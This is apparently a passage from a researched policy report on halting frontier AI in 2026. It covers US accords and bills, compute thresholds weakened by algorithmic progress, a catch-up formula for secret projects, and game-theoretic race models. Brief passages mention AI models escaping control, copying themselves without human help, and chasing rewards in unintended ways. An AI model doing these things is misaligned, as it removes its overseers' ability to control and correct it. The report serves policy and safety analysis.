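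The White House has preferred voluntary promises. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes an August meeting where the government and the largest AI companies tried to agree on how officials would handle frontier models, without publishing the rules. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with leaders of Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been calling for a slowdown.

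Under the accord, each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also has no penalties, and the companies did not settle who would choose the auditors (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the promises into law over time (Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text at length).

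### Proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy news site Transformer, compares three major proposals for frontier AI from members of Congress. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that would have stopped states from regulating AI model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as a separate bill in July 2026, seven weeks after the draft appeared, which the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress. Trahan has since rewritten the bill. Her version would add audits of recursive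 self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes as of *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). According to Transformer, her version contains no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A company could still train the model and use it internally while waiting for approval, and much of the concern about automated research involves unreleased models.

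The SAFE AI Act comes closest to controlling development. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. A very strict limit might amount to a halt, but officials would have to choose to set one. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028, about when Chan and colleagues expect AI systems to be able to carry out research projects lasting months.

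| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Strongest power to stop something |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Withdraw a model from the European market |
| US reporting order of 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | None |
| California and New York frontier laws | In force; starts January 2027 | None |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill under revision | Block a dangerous model |
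| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Refuse permission to release a model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Limit the growth of capabilities |

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Because the bill would not ban all further AI development, regulators would have to recognise when a company was approaching superintelligence.

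### What holds governments back

The most common objection to acting alone is that the United States could lose its lead to China. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, which it considers enough time for a useful slowdown at home. Others consider any loss of the lead too great a risk, and Amodei rejects a pause partly because of the danger that authoritarian states will build advanced AI first.

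The economy is another reason for caution. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump sees the industry as critical to global competition and an engine of the stock market. Spending on data centres has sped up American growth and raised the value of many people's savings. When Huang resigned from Nvidia in November, the company lost about $1 trillion in market value within days. A halt that let companies keep serving customers would protect their current revenue, but it could still cause a crash because investors have paid for the growth they expect from better models.

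Trump successfully pushed to have Huang reinstated, which shows how closely a government can identify its interests with those of a company it is supposed to regulate. The companies that strict rules would affect most also signed the White House accord, which relies largely on them to police themselves.

Antitrust law makes it risky for companies to slow down together without a government order. In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.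 This is an argument for legislation, because companies that were all ordered by law to stop would not need an agreement with one another.

Some people worry more about the power such a law would give the government. A president who could close data centres could also favour friends and punish critics. The June directive was a small example, since Anthropic said officials gave it no written details of their concern. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported extensive safety testing, but objected to "the idea of the government picking the customers". Clear limits, published reasons and a right of appeal would reduce this danger, though each would also give a company more ways to delay a halt.

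### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published an outline for legislation that would require companies to assess risks before training or internally using advanced models, and would let the government block models that fail independent tests. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wrote that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

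David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry instead of the public, often through rules that only established companies can afford to follow. Sacks had been making a similar complaint since the summer, when he accused Amodei of wanting a DMV, the American office that issues driving licences, for AI. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

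Anthropic's earlier legislative work gives some support to the suspicion, though not quite to Sacks's version of it. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. The Commerce Department would have needed a federal judge's approval, and no other federal agency could have suspended a model, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains.

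Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this draft would have made it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The June directive supports him, because the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw two models with a letter, without going to a judge. Hashim thinks the rules would have been too weak for large companies, whereas Sacks fears rules that would be too heavy for everyone else. Anthropic's framework would have applied only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion, so small competitors would have escaped its costs until they became large. A waiting period would also delay Anthropic's own next model, which is some evidence that staying ahead is not its only aim.

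Most Americans want AI to move more slowly. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin cites polling in which 67 per cent of respondents said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. Four in five, and almost 80 per cent of Republicans, wanted to keep safety rules even if the rules slowed development. These results make it hard to argue that AI companies invented the demand for regulation. But people who think AI is moving too quickly may be satisfied with audits or a short delay, so the polling does not show that most people want a halt.

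In November, voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, and 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The local measures can block new buildings but do not affect chips already running elsewhere.

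The Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 seats in the House. If they all supported a bill, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic that lets a minority block most legislation. To override a veto from Trump, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks winning those votes will be hard at present levels of concern, and that a bill weak enough to get them might not be very useful. He expects more agreement on narrower measures, such as protecting model weights from theft.

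California could act without the federal government. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, has recommended giving the state the power to shut down a model in an emergency and to cap the compute a company uses for AI systems doing AI research. Wiblin argues in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies could not move all their researchers out of the state within a few months, and that the rules could also apply, with some limits, to companies that do business there. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through, and Democrats hold more than two thirds of the seats in both houses of the legislature, which returns on 7 December. The companies might still challenge the rules in court. Wiblin considers the plan much stronger than anything a government had proposed before, but it would fall short of a halt because the cap would not restrict ordinary training runs.

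## How better algorithms weaken control over hardware

The thresholds in the EU's AI Act and California's frontier law, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, stay fixed while developers learn to get more out of each operation. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from IT之家. If so, a 10²⁶ threshold would miss most of that year's models from a leading developer.

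### Why a fixed threshold loses force

Better algorithms also let developers do more with a fixed amount of compute, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. If methods become three times as efficient, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP does the work that used to take 3 × 10²⁶. Researchers call this larger figure the run's effective compute.

A legal threshold measures only the number of operations, so regulators have to lower it as fast as methods improve to keep the same capability out of reach. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁶ after 25 months and to 10²⁵ after 50. By then, inspectors would have to find buildings with 1,000 H100s instead of industrial complexes with 100,000, and satellites can't reliably find sites anywhere near that small.

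Current regulation may move toward a higher compute threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the AI Act lets officials update its threshold but gives no formula for doing so, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶. Raising it makes sense if officials want to supervise only the few largest developers, since growing budgets push more models past the threshold every year. A halt is meant to keep anyone from reaching a capability, so its threshold would have to fall as algorithms improve.

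### The catch-up formula

Suppose a halt freezes the frontier while a secret project carries on with a fraction f of the compute that went into the leading model. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, then after t months the project needs only 2^(−t/h) of the original amount. It catches up when that share has fallen to f, which happens after

t = h × log₂(1/f) months.

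With 10 per cent of the leader's compute, the project has to wait for 3.3 halvings, and with 1 per cent for 6.6.

Carlsmith does this calculation with a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of 5 to 14 months. At that pace, a project with 10 per cent of the compute it needs would wait about 27 months, and one with 1 per cent about 53 months. Other estimates of the pace are similar or much faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites the eight-month figure along with a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and an estimate of threefold a year by Gundlach and colleagues, based on the falling price of AI. Barnett cites a range from 3 to 60 times a year.

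| Yearly gain in efficiency | Halving time | Wait with 10% of the compute | Wait with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (slow end of Ho and colleagues' range) | 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |
| 2.8-fold (their central estimate) | 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 25 months | 50 months |
| 4-fold | 6 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months | 13 months |

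A project short of chips can also train for longer. If the leader's run took three months, training for twelve gives the project four times as much compute from the same machines. It then doesn't have to wait for the compute needed to halve twice, which would take 16 months at the eight-month rate, but it trains for nine months longer.

However, a project that catches up with a frozen frontier only gets a model like those everybody may still use, and a halt is meant to prevent more capable ones. If a model capable enough to be dangerous would take D times the compute of the leading model, the wait becomes h × log₂(D/f). With D = 10, a project with 10 per cent of the leader's compute would need 53 months instead of 27. Nobody knows the right value of D. It is close to 1 if today's best models are one step from danger, and larger if danger is far off, in which case a halt should hold for much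 longer.

### Whether a small project gets the full gain

The formula also assumes that the secret project benefits from every improvement, although many give their full benefit only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a design that saves about 10 per cent of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Estimates of progress at large companies would then overstate what a project with a hundred chips could gain, but would be more accurate for a hidden site of 10,000 chips, which can do runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

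Small experiments have found slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public model designs and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about three hours. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, or 1.9 times a year. At that rate, a project with 10 per cent of the leader's compute would wait about 44 months for efficiency gains to make up the difference. The tests used fairly easy questions, mostly multiple choice, so they may miss improvements that matter more to advanced models.

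Gains from better data would be harder to control under a halt than gains from better models. Rules on research would probably concentrate on new designs and training algorithms. But if Patel and Han's result holds at larger scale, a project could gain more by choosing and cleaning its training text better, and that work looks much like ordinary data processing.

Volunteers have also made large gains in a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, where they compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same hardware. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each 1 per cent speed-up took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models budgets of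 up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version. The best two improved it by about 1 and 1.5 per cent, though newer models may do better. The contest depends on people publishing their methods for others to build on, and a strict halt would forbid them from doing so.

### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI released data that might point to a faster pace. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, in this case from OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics.

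Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these numbers for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Cutting the waiting times in the table to a seventh would be a mistake, because loss also falls when a company uses more compute. Pachocki credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research and a stock of unused compute all at once. In that case the steep line comes from using up a backlog, and there is little reason to expect it to continue. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure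 of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, but doubts this.

A backlog would be a problem for a halt too. If researchers kept improving methods while nobody was allowed to use them in a large run, the first developer to break the rules would get all the improvements at once. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic objected to limits on pretraining for a similar reason, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train. Pachocki thinks AI systems could conceivably produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the one he has seen in mathematics.

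### Gains from reasoning and longer inference

Developers can also improve models after pretraining. They use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to work through many intermediate steps before answering. These models can often solve harder problems if they run for longer, which is called inference scaling. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

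Kaplan's data show that a measure of pretraining leaves out much of this. According to IT之家, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o3.

These numbers matter because Pachocki proposed a limit on loss as a shared safety standard. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models better. Unlike a FLOP threshold, such a limit does not weaken as algorithms improve, since a company with better methods reaches it sooner. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, companies could manipulate the measure, and it would push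 them towards reinforcement learning, which can teach models to chase rewards in unintended ways. Using a loss limit to enforce a halt would also be difficult because a developer has to hand over a model before anyone else can measure its loss, and a secret project would not do so.

A rule that counts compute in every stage of training would include reinforcement learning, but not the compute a finished model uses when it runs for longer. Barnett thinks governments might have to monitor inference if running models for longer made them dangerous. He adds that such runs might need so much compute that they would be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. Aguirre's proposed cap on how fast a model runs is another way to address this risk.

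### Training spread over many sites

Better algorithms shorten h in the formula. Distributed training, in which separate data centres work on one model, raises f instead, because it lets a project combine machines that are each too small to notice. Ten hidden sites with 1 per cent of the leader's compute each would together have 10 per cent, and at the eight-month rate they would catch up after 27 months instead of 53. If the inefficiency of working apart raised the compute needed by 30 per cent, the project would take only about three months longer, which would help inspectors very little.

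Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on making distributed training more efficient. He suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters or, more intrusively, lower the size at which monitoring begins. Internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers between sites, though he accepts that a competent violator might avoid detection. In that case, intelligence agencies would have to find the project by other means.

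### What governments could lose for good

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett identifies fifteen developments that would leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all eventually wanted to. He sorts them into four groups and judges how easily governments could undo each one.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of control over hardware | Ways to defeat the monitoring of chips | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | |
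| Erosion of the training threshold | | Distributed training; failure of restrictions on research | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI and inference scaling |
| Dangerous models | | | Development; release of the weights; release of models that act on their own |
| Loss of political feasibility | Influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; lack of deterrence | Society's dependence on AI and support for it; geopolitical change | |

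These grades are Barnett's judgement and aren't based on measurements, but the pattern is plausible. A government can change its mind about inspections or stand up to a lobby, but it can't make researchers forget a method they have all read or recall a file that thousands of people have copied. The problems with hardware fall in between, because finding scattered chips would be slow and expensive but the chips would still exist somewhere.

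If restrictions on research fail, methods keep improving and inspectors have to watch smaller clusters. If inspectors have also lost track of many chips, there are more small clusters to watch. Barnett thinks compute-based control would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a dangerous model.

A less extreme example is a server with eight H100s, which could perform about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, roughly a four-hundredth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, they would close that gap in about five and a half years, or in a year and a half if the yearly gain were sixtyfold. It would probably take longer, since many improvements work poorly at small scale and one server may not have enough memory for a large model.

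### Why use is harder to restrain than training

Barnett's central advice is to prevent anyone from training dangerous models. He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, do much of the work of building a model that could, or be modified to do either. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster. If the halt began earlier, they could ignore most small clusters.

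Models that can do AI research are especially troublesome, because they could improve algorithms quickly without any new training run. Barnett worries that companies will be strongly tempted to build them, since the danger is less obvious than with a model that could, for example, help make a weapon.

A developer would struggle to prove that it had deleted a dangerous model, because ordinary training leaves many copies. Each group of chips holds the weights, and the developer saves intermediate versions. The developer would also have the best opportunity to keep a copy. If anyone does create such a model, Barnett recommends that governments at least monitor the developer's inference and check continuously that the weights do not leave.

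Published weights weaken control further. If a developer shares a model with a small group, the authorities might still prevent it from spreading, though they could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy. Once thousands of people have downloaded it, Barnett thinks it could be effectively impossible to stop them from running it. The catch-up formula no longer applies either, because a project that has the weights can skip the expensive pretraining and start by modifying the finished model. Losing control of the weights is one of the main differences between open release and selling access online. In June 2026 Anthropic could withdraw two models within hours because the weights were on machines it controlled.

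Barnett's worst case is a dangerous model that can obtain computers and copy itself without human help. He cites a RAND report on extreme responses to such a system, including shutting down the global internet and destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded. He adds that some systems that can spread this way might be far too weak to do large-scale harm.

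Barnett does not say when this would happen. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, and developers cannot be sure what a model will be able to do until they train it, so governments may not realise they have passed the point of no return until afterwards. He concludes that they should act early, for instance by limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and letting them rent computing from large data centres instead. The same uncertainty makes it unclear how urgent the matter is, and someone who expects slow progress could reasonably ask for better evidence before accepting such restrictions.

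### How long a halt could hold

The waiting times in the table assume that algorithms keep improving at their present pace, but a halt would slow that improvement. Fewer people would work on the problem, they would have fewer chips for experiments, and they could not openly learn from each other. Carlsmith expects slower progress for these reasons. The estimates of how fast research would go without most of its compute range from 4 to 35 per cent of its former pace. If progress is now threefold a year, a project with 10 per cent of the leader's compute would catch up after about six years at 35 per cent of that pace, and after about 21 years at 10 per cent. If progress is now sixtyfold a year, the project would catch up after about 1.5 years and 5.5 years respectively.

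A government could undermine a halt by continuing its own algorithmic research in secret. Carlsmith points out that a rival's hidden research programme is much harder to rule out than new data centres. Each side may therefore assume that the other is still working on algorithms and do the same, even if both have given up large training runs. AI systems that do research could also make algorithms improve faster than they do now.

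Regulators can respond by tightening limits on compute as algorithms improve, and Carlsmith suggests building this in from the start. Stricter limits would require more inspection of smaller owners, and he calls the surveillance needed to rule out secret research on algorithms "extremely scary in itself". Chips that meter their own computing might help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough. If the compute needed went on halving every eight months, it would fall 300-fold to 4,000-fold in the meantime.

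Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident that nobody was building catastrophic AI "at least for a few years", and possibly for much longer. He considers the difficulty of restricting algorithms a serious and perhaps fatal obstacle to a halt lasting decades. He thinks the early years would be the most valuable for safety research.

Three academics at the University of California, Berkeley, are more optimistic. In a Mint article about a report they produced with other researchers, they say a pause on frontier training could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Their "hardwired pause" would end production of chips that can train frontier models and gradually replace existing ones with chips that can only run approved models.

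By this formula, a halt can last a decade against a secret project with 10 per cent of the leader's compute only if training efficiency improves by no more than about 1.26-fold a year. The limit is about 1.6-fold if the project has 1 per cent of the leader's compute, and twofold if it has 0.1 per cent. At threefold a year, the lowest common estimate of today's rate, training would become about 59,000 times as efficient in ten years, and some 19 H100s could then match a cluster the size of Colossus 2 running today's methods. A halt could therefore last a decade only if it slowed research considerably or left very few chips in hidden sites.

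The Berkeley group has reason to expect few hidden chips, because the compute available to a violator should shrink each year if nobody makes new training chips and governments retire the old ones. Carlsmith, by contrast, allows for secret projects using chips that have escaped monitoring. Governments can retire only the chips they know about, and the group accepts that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently comprehensive chip census.

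They also consider a different violation, training a model well beyond the current frontier. They argue that this would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the violator would have to pass it off as ordinary commercial work. D is large in this case, which fits the early years of a pause better than the later ones. They concede that cheating becomes easier to hide as algorithms improve. Carlsmith gives more weight to that later period and to the chance that AI systems will do the research. If AI systems speed up research by more than a ban slows it down, even his figure of a few years could be too high.

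## Why countries hesitate to stop before their rivals

Even a halt of only a few years might be worth having, but some government would have to start it. A government able to close its own data centres may refuse to because it expects a rival to carry on and overtake it. President Trump put this as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes as an example of an American view that the race is already under way. Whether refusing makes sense depends on what each side would gain or lose. Researchers often study this with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

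### A race with no way to stop

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams also feel enmity, e, towards each other, ranging from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

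Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. With enmity e, winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a successful rival. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if this is above 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, each team chooses s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If the two teams halve their enmity, the chance of disaster falls to zero, because winning is no longer worth any extra risk.

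In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if the two teams learn their own abilities, or each other's. Inspections that reveal a rival's progress could therefore increase the danger, although Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. They suggest reducing enmity by sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. But every team in their model races, and none can choose not to build the AI.

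### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, added that choice. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, began with an ordinary arms race in which weapons cost each side 1 unit and a side that alone has them takes the other's 10 units. She then supposed that building might destroy everything, which would cost both sides 10 units whoever had built. Her rules give these payoffs to one side:

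| Chance that building destroys everything | Neither builds | It builds alone | Rival builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (arms race) | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. Building earns a country 9 instead of 0 if its rival doesn't build, and loses it 1 instead of 10 if the rival does. Each side therefore builds regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up with −1 when they could have had 0. Only something outside the game, such as an enforceable treaty, can change this.

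At a 50 per cent risk, each side does best by copying the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but can each catch a hare alone. The outcomes where both sides build and where neither builds are stable, because neither side gains by changing its choice alone. But a government that stops risks its rival building anyway, so on these payoffs it should stop only if it thinks its rival is at least 80 per cent likely to stop too.

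When destruction is certain, nobody has a reason to build, whatever others do.

Under the same rules, the game changes at two levels of risk. Above 45 per cent, a country does better not to build if its rival has stopped. Above 90 per cent, it does better not to build even if its rival is building. Grace made up the numbers behind these thresholds, and she points out that extinction is not really ten times as bad as the cost of AI research. If extinction counted as a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the first threshold would fall to about 8 per cent, but the second would stay at 90 per cent. A greater loss from extinction therefore makes a government much more willing to stop if its rival stops, but no more willing to stop alone.

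Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion about superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They call the game a trust dilemma and argue that an existential threat to humanity also threatens each state's survival.

### Carlsmith's example

Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. One of them puts the risk of extinction at 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. In that last case, it expects a world order somewhere between the two that the countries would prefer.

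To model this as a game, we need to know how much the country cares who wins. We assign a value of 1 to a future led by the country itself, 0 to extinction, and v to a future led by its rival. We assume that an outcome without a rush is worth the average of 1 and v, and that if both rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

| | Value if v = 0.5 | Value if v = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.68 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
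| It rushes alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rival rushes alone | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0 |
| Both rush | 0.35 | 0.25 |

In both columns, a country should rush if its rival rushes. If the rival waits, the best choice depends on v, the value the country places on a future led by its rival relative to one it leads itself. A country that thinks a future led by its rival is half as good as its own should wait, since waiting is worth 0.68 and rushing 0.50, and the game is a stag hunt. A country that thinks such a future is as bad as extinction should rush, since waiting is then worth only 0.45, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The change comes at v = 1/9, so with these risks a country is in a prisoner's dilemma only if it thinks a future led by its rival is less than one-ninth as good as its own.

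The choice also depends on how much safer the world becomes when nobody rushes. With v = 0.5, waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of extinction to below a third. If a halt reduced it only to 40 per cent, perhaps because safety research made little progress, the country should rush even if its rival waited.

Carlsmith mentions a more hopeful case, in which a second rushed project adds to the danger from the first. If both projects finished and their failures were independent, humanity's chance of survival would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent. With v = 0.5, rushing after the rival would be worth about 0.15, less than the 0.20 from staying out. Both countries waiting would be the only stable outcome.

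He worries that people assume a prisoner's dilemma without checking. In a stag hunt, that assumption can be self-fulfilling, because a country that is sure its rival will race will race as well. He does not claim that the real incentives favour restraint. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes a related point with cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates. Each city may fear that its enemies will get the treasure first, but their hurry is no evidence that the horses contain treasure rather than soldiers.

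### Governments that do not believe in the danger

These calculations assume that both governments take the risk seriously. A government that thinks the risk is close to zero will race whatever the other does, and Carlsmith points out that it may not even want a mutual halt. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would welcome an enforceable agreement, but a government that sees no danger would see the same agreement as a delay to medicine, growth and military strength. Better inspections cannot solve this, because they would verify a halt that this government does not want.

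Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete experience of it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, think attitudes are changing. They cite polling in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. They also cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at the first global AI safety summit in 2023, and the safety institutes that governments then founded. The polling is better evidence than the government actions, which include an executive order by Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025.

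A sceptical government might still join a halt for other reasons. Carlsmith suggests that it might fear a rival using AI to gain military supremacy, a war to prevent that, or terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

### When one country is ahead

The United States and China are not equal competitors, and Roussel and colleagues built their model partly to find out what difference a lead makes. In the model, each of two states either races or pauses and loses some speed. If a state races and wins, the assumed risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent. The result depends mainly on C, the harm from losing control of superintelligence, expressed as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely.

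In one of their examples, the winner takes everything and both sides can predict the race fairly well. If the two states are equal, their formulas give a prisoner's dilemma or something close to it when C is below about 1.6, and a stag hunt when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races. If losing the race is only 70 per cent as bad, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

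Another outcome is possible when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning whenever both sides make the same choice. For values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader should pause even if the other state races, because it has little to gain from speed. The weaker state should race even if the leader pauses, because that is its best chance of overtaking. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome subversion. An American government that anticipated subversion could agree with every warning about the danger and still expect China to take advantage of a pause.

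Nobody can measure C, so a government would act on its own guess. The model has each state choose only once and treats each state as a single person. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a party facing an election may care more about the next few years than about its country's long-term interest.

### The fear of giving ground to authoritarian states

Some governments and writers would put v close to zero because they think an authoritarian state with advanced AI could dominate the world permanently. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit the trade-off. Democracies might restrain their companies while authoritarian states do not. An international halt might also give those states time to catch up. If inspectors from several countries had to judge when a new model was safe enough to build, they might need to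 see the leader's technical secrets and could pass them on.

Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which argued that a moratorium by the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

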